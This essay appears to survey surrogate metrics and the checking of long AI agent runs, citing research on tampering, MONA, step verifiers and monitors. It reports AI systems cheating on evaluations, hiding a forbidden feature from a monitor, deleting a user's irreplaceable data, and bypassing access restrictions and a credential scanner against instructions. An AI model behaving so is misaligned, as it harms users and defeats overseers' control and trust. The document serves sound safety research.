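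Suppose a program chooses among 100 possible changes to a website, predicting from past data that the long-term outcome will rise by half as much as a short-term measure. This is right for 95 of the changes, which raise the short-term measure by between 1 and 6 points, spread evenly. The other five raise it by 10 points but also do 8 points of hidden harm to the long-term outcome. An auditor who checked the predictions for random changes would find them right 95% of the time. But the program picks the change with the highest prediction, which is always one of the harmful five, so the long-term outcome falls by 3 points instead of rising by the predicted 5. Choosing at random would have gained about 1.5 points on average. A wider search makes this worse because it is more likely to find a harmful change with a high score.

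Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks as a surrogate for purchases. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked often went on to buy. A misleading advertisement can attract just as many clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Adding time spent on the website as a second surrogate would reduce the error. But a system rewarded for both would favour advertisements that keep people on the site, whether or not they buy anything.

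A surrogate index can still be useful for making choices when the options are limited. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares ways of deciding which customers to target. From the second month on, the effect estimated with an index was indistinguishable from the effect on actual revenue over 18 months. A policy chosen with the index detectably beat existing practice, but one chosen directly on one to six months of revenue did not. These policies only select customers and can't introduce new treatments, though, which leaves few ways to exploit the index's errors.

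Another option is to learn from how past treatments changed both the short-term and long-term measures, which avoids relying on differences between people. Netflix built a new metric this way. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that the company compared it with the old metric on 123 past tests, adopted it, and has since computed it for 257. The researchers chose those 123 because the tests resembled those they expected to run next. Past tests would not cover an AI system that finds a new way to raise the metric. Developers could correct the predictor once the long-term results came in, but by then they might have been rewarding the wrong behaviour for years.

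### Tampering with the measurement

In CAST, the measurements were accurate, since the drugs did suppress the irregular beats. A capable AI system might instead falsify the measurements. This is called *measurement tampering*, which means making a measurement look good without bringing about what it is meant to measure.

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could learn to recognise tampering from examples that contain none. Their *trusted set* contains cases simple enough for people to be sure that the measurements are right. The *untrusted set* contains harder cases, including *fake positives*, in which all the measurements report success although the task has failed. The model has to distinguish fake positives from real successes without seeing the true labels for the untrusted set.

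The benchmark has four datasets. One contains short programs that may remove a diamond from a virtual vault, along with several measurements of whether it is still there. Another has stories about an AI system told to make a profit and an auditor who checks the accounts. A third involves conditional edits to a text. The last contains programs and the results of tests on them. Its trusted programs have four lines or fewer, so the model has to generalise from short programs to long ones.

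The scores are AUCs, which here measure the chance that a real success gets a higher score than a fake one. Training only on trusted cases was unreliable. On the stories, some classifiers trained this way scored well below 0.5, so they rated the fakes higher more often than not. The features that marked success in the simple stories were more common among the fakes in the harder ones.

A better method used disagreement between measurements. If one indicates success and another failure, something has probably interfered with one of them. Roger and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise these inconsistent cases, then applied it to cases where all the measurements indicated success. It beat the simple methods on three of the four sets. On the set of tested programs, no method improved much on the simple ones, partly because the models could barely predict the test results. The paper contradicts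 itself about whether the best methods came close, on the diamond programs, to a classifier trained on the true labels, but they clearly didn't on the other sets.

The method relies on tampering sometimes failing and leaving a contradiction, and a more capable system might leave fewer contradictions. The benchmark dates from 2023, and the researchers designed its fakes themselves, since no model had learned to tamper during training.

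### How the definition of cheating changes a result

By 2026, evaluators were meeting the problem in models that companies planned to release. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, without solving the task as intended. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depends on how it counts these attempts:

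| Detected cheating counts as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards the attempt) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though every row covers the same model and the same attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

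Each rule creates its own error. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model for work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. All three rules also count undetected cheating as success, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It concluded from OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

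METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. Developers who train a model until their monitor stops flagging it can't easily tell whether the model has stopped cheating or learned to hide its cheating.

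### Looking one step ahead

Developers usually deal with exploited rewards by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward, which works only for behaviour they can recognise. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that doesn't depend on detecting bad behaviour. The method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the system to look only one step ahead and relies on an overseer to consider longer-term effects.

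Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose its present action so as to maximise

r_1 + γr_2 + γ²r_3 + …,

where r_1 is the immediate reward, the other r's are the rewards for later steps, and γ is the discount. An early action that makes the later rewards easier to exploit therefore pays off. MONA maximises only

r_1 + a_1,

where a_1 is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the present action will be later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action eventually leads to.

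Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests and easy tests both earn a reward of 0.9 for being correct. The program then earns 0.6 for passing 60% of the thorough tests, or 1.0 for passing all of the easy ones. In ordinary training, the reward for writing the tests includes what the program earns later, so easy tests are favoured by 1.9 to 1.5. Under MONA, writing the tests earns 0.9 in both cases, so the model has no reason to make them easier. An overseer who valued thoroughness could also give the thorough tests more approval.

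In a blog post on the method, also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish between foresight that comes from the reward and foresight that comes from optimisation. When a person decides how much reward a step deserves, the system learns plans whose value that person can see. A system that optimises the total reward over many steps can discover plans that nobody understands, some excellent and some harmful.

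### MONA's experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods. The first was the test-writing task, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the model. After ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were correct but too easy. It scored well on them but poorly on better tests that the researchers had kept hidden. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden ones.

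In the second setting, a model read a loan application, wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, and decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored almost perfectly and hardly ever set off a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its score fell sharply, so it must have been passing the information in a form the monitor missed. With MONA, the model scored about 70%, and changing the nationality made no difference.

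The concealment may have had little to do with the monitor. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and so rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still concealed it. They suspect Gemini tended not to mention nationality even before this training.

The third setting was a simple grid world in which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects this, so an agent that interferes with the camera can score twice. Agents that optimised only one step ahead left the camera alone, while those that optimised many more steps ahead interfered with it. The researchers also added random errors to the overseer's approval. Agents then had to optimise further ahead to do the task well, but even with large errors, there was a range of steps over which they could do this without interfering with the camera.

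These tasks are small. The two with language models have only two steps each, and the longer one doesn't use a language model. They show that MONA can remove an incentive when researchers know what to look for, but not how well it would work over hundreds of steps.

### Why approval can't come from outcomes

MONA stops working if the overseer bases approval on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, approval for a summary depended on the score of the decision a fixed copy of a model made after reading it. The model being trained soon learned to write summaries that influenced the copy's decision according to nationality. Running the copy to get a score is a rollout like those in Wang and colleagues' *Math-Shepherd*, and Farquhar and colleagues rule out such labels for MONA. They have the same worry about Liang and colleagues' method of showing raters simulated consequences, although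 they acknowledge that this method addresses a different problem, misleading answers within a single step.

Better forecasting doesn't remove the difficulty, because the overseer needs to know whether a plan is good, and a forecast only predicts its score. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who asks a prediction market how well each loan summary will score. If traders noticed the hidden nationality, they would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why. If the final score in Arun's chain could be exploited, a forecaster trained through that chain would likewise predict high scores for plans that exploit it.

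### What MONA costs

MONA almost always yields less of the measured reward than ordinary training, because it isn't designed to maximise the total. Where the reward is accurate, as in a board game, less reward means worse performance. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, for which they would try better monitoring first.

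Developers can compromise by letting the system optimise over a few steps, which usually improves performance but gives the system more room to exploit the reward. They also have to decide how much work counts as one step. If a step is a whole day's work, the system can do a great deal of harm within it. MONA doesn't protect against cheating that takes only one step. In some runs of the test-writing task, for instance, the model found a way to pass its tests within a single step without properly solving the problem.

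The system still benefits from making each step look good to the overseer. A commenter on the blog post asks whether this would produce agents that please their judges and get nothing done. One reply gives the example of booking a restaurant table. The overseer might carelessly approve a click on the menu, but would then see the wrong page and approve going back, so the error wastes only a little time. If a mistake stays hidden for years, the overseer can't correct it this way.

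MONA wouldn't have prevented the deaths in CAST. The doctors expected the drugs to help, so an overseer with their knowledge would have approved the treatment. In the earlier example, an overseer who doesn't know about the 8 points of harm also expects a gain of 5. MONA does stop training from searching through long plans for whatever the overseer has overlooked. Farquhar and colleagues say this still doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because a series of steps that each look best to people may end badly, and a model may have acquired goals that its training didn't directly reward.

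### Predicting long-task ability from simpler skills

Surrogates might also help evaluators who can't run enough long tests. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues, in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025), suggest that success on long tasks depends on simpler skills such as persistence, dexterity and adaptability. They wrote programs that generate short tests of these skills, then compared AI agents' scores on them with the agents' results on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems.

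One simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three others had correlations above 0.8. One of the short tests takes about 10 steps but correlated strongly with many tests that take hundreds. Brown and colleagues also used the short tests to predict agents' SWE-bench scores. The predictions were correct, but the error bars were large, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

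High correlations are easier to get here than they might seem. Newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so two tests can rank models in the same order without measuring the same skill. Picking the best of several short tests also makes a high correlation more likely by chance. SWE-bench also isn't a very distant target, since its problems take hundreds of steps, while the tasks that most concern evaluators could take weeks.

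Prentice's criterion suggests a more demanding test, in which researchers train some agents specifically to be more adaptable and see whether their results on long tasks improve as much as the short test predicts. If developers instead trained agents on the 10-step test itself, the scores could rise without any change in what the agents can do over a week, and the correlation of 0.95 would no longer apply to them.

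## Checking long agent runs piece by piece

Brown and colleagues' short tests estimate how well an agent will do on long tasks in general, but they don't show whether it did one particular task properly. For that, someone has to check the run itself, and a run that lasts for hours is hard to check as a whole. A trusted check may still work on small parts of it, such as one edit to a file or one figure in a report.

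Systems that check runs this way split the run into pieces, check each piece against evidence in the *environment* (the files, programs and data the agent worked on), and combine the verdicts. Developers can then use the verdicts to select the best of several finished runs, guide the agent while it works, or train the agent by rewarding the pieces that passed. Only training turns the verdicts into labels. Verdicts that work well for selection and guidance, which leave the agent's model unchanged, may still be unsafe to train on, because a model in training can learn to exploit their errors.

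### How errors on the pieces add up

Suppose a run has fifty pieces and the verifier judges each one correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that it judges all fifty correctly is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605.

If errors are independent, a verifier that is 99% accurate on each piece has a 13% chance of judging every piece of a 200-piece run correctly. To judge every piece correctly in 95% of fifty-piece runs, it would need to be about 99.9% accurate on each piece.

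The simplest way to combine the verdicts is to pass a run only if every piece passes. Most of the errors are then false alarms. The verifier wrongly rejects a sound run about 40% of the time. It passes a run with one bad piece only if it misses that piece and clears the other 49, which happens about 0.6% of the time. If 80 runs out of 100 are sound and 20 have one bad piece, the verifier rejects about 52, of which 32 are sound. A developer who trained an agent on these verdicts would penalise more sound runs than bad ones.

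If the verifier's errors were independent, checking rejected pieces a second time would reduce the share of sound runs that fail to about 0.5%, and the verifier would still catch a bad piece 98% of the time. But a model that misreads a document once will probably misread it again, much as van Hecke and colleagues' drone tended to miss the same wall in successive images.

### Guiding an agent with audits

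An agent that judges its own progress may record a subtask as finished when it isn't, and then build on the mistake. To prevent this, *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among a manager, an executor and an auditor. (A *harness* is the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work.) The manager keeps a record of what the task requires and what is already done, and sets one limited subtask at a time, with criteria for accepting the result. The executor does the subtask, and the auditor then inspects the result with tools that can read files and screens but not change them.

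The manager has no access to the computer and relies on the audit reports. The auditor sees the executor's summary, but not its reasoning or the full record of its actions, so it has to find its own evidence. If the auditor changes any files it inspects, its report can't count as proof that the subtask is complete. Each executor starts with only the audited facts and has up to 30 minutes. With a limit of 25 rounds, the executors can work for up to 12.5 hours in total.

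In one test, the agent had to repair a spreadsheet formula and provide screenshots from before and after. Without the harness, it changed the spreadsheet before taking all the "before" screenshots and scored 0.45. With the harness, the missing screenshots stayed on the manager's list, so the next executor took them first, and the score rose to 0.87. Timing matters because no later check can recover a state the agent has overwritten.

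The table shows the share of tasks that the agent fully completed:

| Test | Model | Without the harness | With the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (mixed screen and command-line work) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (desktop work) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks only | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% |

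The paper's abstract gives the last row as 20.0% and 34.3%, but the gain is about five tasks either way. On OSWorld, the agents without the harness could only take one screen action at a time, while those with it could also use the command line, so better tools may explain part of the improvement. The first two rows are a fairer comparison because the agent used the same coding software in both columns. But in those rows too, the harness adds a written task record and a fresh start for each subtask as well as the audits, so the results don't show how much the audits contributed.

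With the harness, Qwen processed 2.3 times as much text on WeaveBench but 24% less on Terminal-Bench. Ma and colleagues note that an audit can detect a wrong result but can't supply an ability the model lacks. The system doesn't change the model, so it produces no training labels.

### Selecting among finished runs

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) splits finished work into claims, such as a revenue figure in a report. A model attempts the same task ten times, then checks the results without an answer key. In a simplified example with three attempts, two give revenue as 100 million dollars and the third gives 120 million dollars. One checker investigates the disagreement and finds that the first two attempts used a draft, while the third used the final report. A second checker looks for errors in what all three attempts agree on and finds that the currency should be euros.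 The model then reviews both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and corrects it.

Agreement between repeated attempts at a task was weak evidence that a claim was right. The researchers studied 1,692 claims from Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at banking, legal and consulting tasks. When all ten attempts gave the same value for a claim, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right for 74% of the claims, but the most common value was right for only 47%.

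The scores below are averages over five sets of long tasks:

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Selection by the same model with tools but without VeriHarness's procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, selection only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, selection and correction | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Perfect selection from the ten attempts | 62.7 | 63.1 |

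Selection with VeriHarness achieved just under a third of the gain that perfect selection would have. The method is also expensive. The researchers spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $40 per set of ten, before any checking.

On the professional tasks, selection helped mostly where the attempts disagreed. It raised the score by 6.1 points there, compared with 0.6 points where all ten gave the same answer. The second checker never rejected a unanimous claim that was right, but it failed to reject many that were wrong. In about 70% of these failures, it had checked a correct intermediate result and the error was in a later step.

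Zhang and colleagues also let the model write new instructions for its checkers after seeing which development tasks the checkers had got wrong. On two sets of tasks, it learned to warn them that an answer can be wrong even if every attempt reached it and the checker gets it again by repeating the calculation.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, instead trained a separate verifier called Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, to judge each step of a run. Its labels came from people. A step counted as wrong if it changed something, was a mistake given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from solving the task. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two people's agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was,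 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the other steps, the researchers verified the labels already in the collections that the runs came from.

The labels required human work and gave no reasons, so the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash write explanations for them. They showed it the right label for each step and kept only explanations whose verdicts matched the labels. Scout first learned to reproduce these explanations, then practised writing its own and was rewarded when its verdicts matched the labels.

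Most steps in a run are correct, which makes it tempting for a verifier to pass everything. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that it passes and R_i the share of wrong steps that it flags. If the reward were the average of the two, passing everything would earn 0.5. For runs with mistakes, the researchers instead used

reward = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × V,

where V is 1 if the verdict on whether the run contains a mistake is right and 0 otherwise. Passing everything now earns nothing.

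The paper includes a table of *precision* and *recall*, but it scores six large general-purpose models and not Scout. Precision is the share of flagged runs that really contain a mistake, and recall is the share of runs with a mistake that the model flags. F1, their harmonic mean, is high only when both are high. Here are two of the six models, with a simple rule for comparison, calculated from the number of runs of each kind:

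| Runs | Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | GPT-5.5 | 60.9% | 82.0% | 69.9% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.0% | 31.7% | 42.8% |
| | Flag every run | 51.0% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Computer use | GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 97.8% | 87.2% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.5% | 92.2% | 88.2% |
| | Flag every run | 75.0% | 100% | 85.7% |

On the software runs, only GPT-5.5 of the six had a higher F1 than flagging everything, and it flagged more than half of the correct runs. On the computer-use runs, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1, but it was only 2.5 points above flagging everything. Finding the first mistake was even harder, and the best of the six found it in 26.8% of the faulty software runs and 32.3% of the faulty computer-use runs. Rahman and colleagues report that Scout does this better than much larger models.

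They then used Scout to choose among several runs of the same task. Compared with single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, this raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same runs, the results were 84.3% and 75.8%. Scout's gain is seven or eight tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has only 89, and 12 of the 500 tasks on SWE-bench Verified. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt, so Scout's advantage over the best single agent there is only 1.2 points.

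Scout had also trained on runs from the same two families of tests, and the paper doesn't say whether any of the tasks overlapped. If they did, Scout may have partly learned what a good solution to a particular task looks like. This concern doesn't apply to BixBench, a set of biology data problems, because Scout didn't train on any runs from it. Using Scout to choose raised success there from 50.1% to 53.2%.

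### Training the agent on the verdicts

In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) use verdicts on pieces of a run to train the agent itself. A program extracts parts of the run that it can check by fixed rules, so no person has to label them. For example, it tests whether a quoted passage appears in the cited source, whether both sides of an equation are equal, or whether code passes the agent's own tests when they are rerun.

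The total reward for a run is

R = wE + (1 − w)P,

where E is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, P is a score between 0 and 1 for the checks that passed, and w sets how much the final answer counts. Each check's share of P goes to the step that produced the piece.

P helps most when several attempts at a question all fail or all succeed, because they all earn the same reward for the final answer. If w is 0.5, two wrong attempts with P scores of 0.75 and 0.25 earn 0.375 and 0.125, so training can favour the first.

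On HotpotQA, which has questions that require facts from more than one article, Xu and colleagues compared several rewards for the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B:

| Reward during training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 46.78% |
| Pieces only, checked against evidence that people had marked | 47.27% |
| Final answer only | 57.73% |
| Final answer, plus pieces judged by a language model | 58.28% |
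| Final answer, plus pieces checked by fixed rules | 60.18% |
| Final answer, plus pieces checked against the marked evidence | 61.40% |

In the second row, the labels for the pieces were as good as the researchers could make them, yet training on those labels alone hardly improved the answers. The labels became useful only when the model was also rewarded for its final answer.

Under this formula, rewards for pieces can favour a wrong answer over a right one. After the first 50 training updates, the researchers draw w at random between 0 and 1 for each question. Whenever w is below 0.5, a wrong answer that passes every check earns more than a right answer that passes none. At w = 0.3, for example, the wrong answer earns 0.7 and the right answer earns 0.3. Such extreme cases may be rare, but a smaller imbalance of this kind could still favour careful-looking work with a wrong conclusion.

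Xu and colleagues acknowledge that passing a check establishes only the property tested, and that the final answer may still be wrong. On mathematics problems with pictures, rewards from a language model worked slightly better than the researchers' fixed rules (35.20% against 34.54%). The rules can confirm that the agent looked at the part of the picture it claims to have used, but not that it understood what was there. The researchers also say that their agents' runs were short, so the experiments don't show whether the method would work on runs lasting hours.

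VeriHarness might supply labels for longer work, because it records the evidence and verdict for every claim it checks. Zhang and colleagues call training on these records a natural next step, but they haven't tried it. The method doesn't yet give each attempt an overall score that training could use as a reward. Errors it misses would also matter more in training, because the model would learn to repeat them. When the method is used for selection, each missed error spoils only one report.

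### When every piece passes and the run still fails

Suppose a user gives an agent a budget of $100 and forbids any single purchase above $20. The agent makes ten purchases of $15. Each passes the check on single purchases, but the total is $150. A developer could easily add a check on the total because the user stated the budget, but it is much harder to add one for a requirement the user took for granted.

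Rahman and colleagues' data show how often verdicts on steps and results for whole runs disagree. They compared the human labels with each benchmark's own test of the final result in 2,518 runs:

| | Task solved | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake marked | about 810 | 588 |
| Mistake marked | 343 | about 780 |

A rule that passed a run only if nobody had marked a mistake would misjudge 931 runs, or 37%. About 42% of the runs without a marked mistake failed. The researchers say these failures built up gradually, with no single decisive error. But 44% of the solved software runs contained a mistake that did not matter or that the agent overcame. The researchers attribute many of these recoveries to failing tests and error messages, which exposed the mistake in time.

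Checking only the last step of a run doesn't solve the problem either, because in about 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, that step was correct when judged on its own.

This comparison uses the benchmarks' tests, not a person's judgement of the complete run. A run can pass the test after doing something its user would never have allowed. In one case, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project, so it deleted the largest directory it could find. The build succeeded and the benchmark counted the task as solved, but the directory held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute.

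Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the complete runs and identified 65 unsafe actions, 54% of them on steps that the human labels marked as correct. The labels record whether a step leads away from solving the task, so a step that deletes someone's data can still be marked correct. A simple keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions. The totals are uncertain, since the number of solved runs that included an irreversible, destructive action ranged from 3 to 14 depending on which of two models judged them.

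*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan et al., 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether a monitor can find the decisions that a user would want to know about. One part contains 100 software projects, each with five deliberate changes that pass the existing tests but break behaviour described in the documentation. For example, a program that should accept only exact answers might start accepting answers with a similar meaning. It would still run and print plausible scores, but the scores would no longer measure exact matches. In a second part, the researchers removed requirements from the documentation, and the monitor has to find behaviour that the remaining text doesn't specify.

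The third part uses 100 real conversations between programmers and coding agents. Each record stops just before the user objects, and the monitor has to identify the decision that prompted the objection. The objection helps to label the earlier work, as a resolved event labels an earlier forecast. This part comes closest to testing a monitor against a user's judgement of a long run, although each label covers only one decision.

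Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors. When the models read the original conversations, even the best cited a relevant piece of evidence in only 55% of cases. For three of the models, the researchers also compared records of different lengths, and the average fell from 67% on the shortest third to 42% on the longest.

The researchers then used a program to organise the evidence before the monitor read it. The program grouped each user request with the agent's actions and response, and placed each group in order under its task. This raised the best result to 61% and the average on the longest records to 53%. A monitor scores a hit if it cites at least one relevant piece of evidence, so these figures don't show how many false alarms a user would have to read.

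They also added the method to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, the checks on a connection to an online service had all passed, but only because the program was reusing a saved response. The monitor reported to the user that nobody had tested the live connection. Without the monitor, Codex had not mentioned this.

### What OpenAI saw only in long use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, a post from July 2026, describes similar failures in real use. The company gave some staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, then paused access after they saw unwanted behaviour that existing tests hadn't revealed.

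Persistence was part of the explanation. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. On one task, it was told to post the results only to an internal messaging service, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for a public submission. The model followed the public rules. It spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access and then published its work, so a ten-minute test would have ended before it succeeded.

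In another case, an automatic scanner blocked the model from using a credential, so the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. The model had openly described what it was doing, both to the user and in its reasoning, so anyone who read the whole record could have seen the purpose that a scanner checking one action at a time could not detect.

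OpenAI then added a monitor that follows the whole run as it develops and checks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests. It had found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long runs, so it trained the new model to retain them better.

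To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and the company judged all the misses to be of low severity. OpenAI gave no numbers, and the model didn't necessarily try the same thing each time. One of the misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. It timed out before it ran and did no damage, but someone with work running on the same machine might have rated it as more severe.

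After restoring limited access, OpenAI saw no serious attempts to get around the safeguards for several weeks. This is encouraging, but the company relies partly on the same monitor to find such attempts. OpenAI uses the monitor's verdicts to interrupt and guide the model. If developers also trained the model on those verdicts, the absence of warnings from the monitor would be much weaker evidence that the runs were safe.
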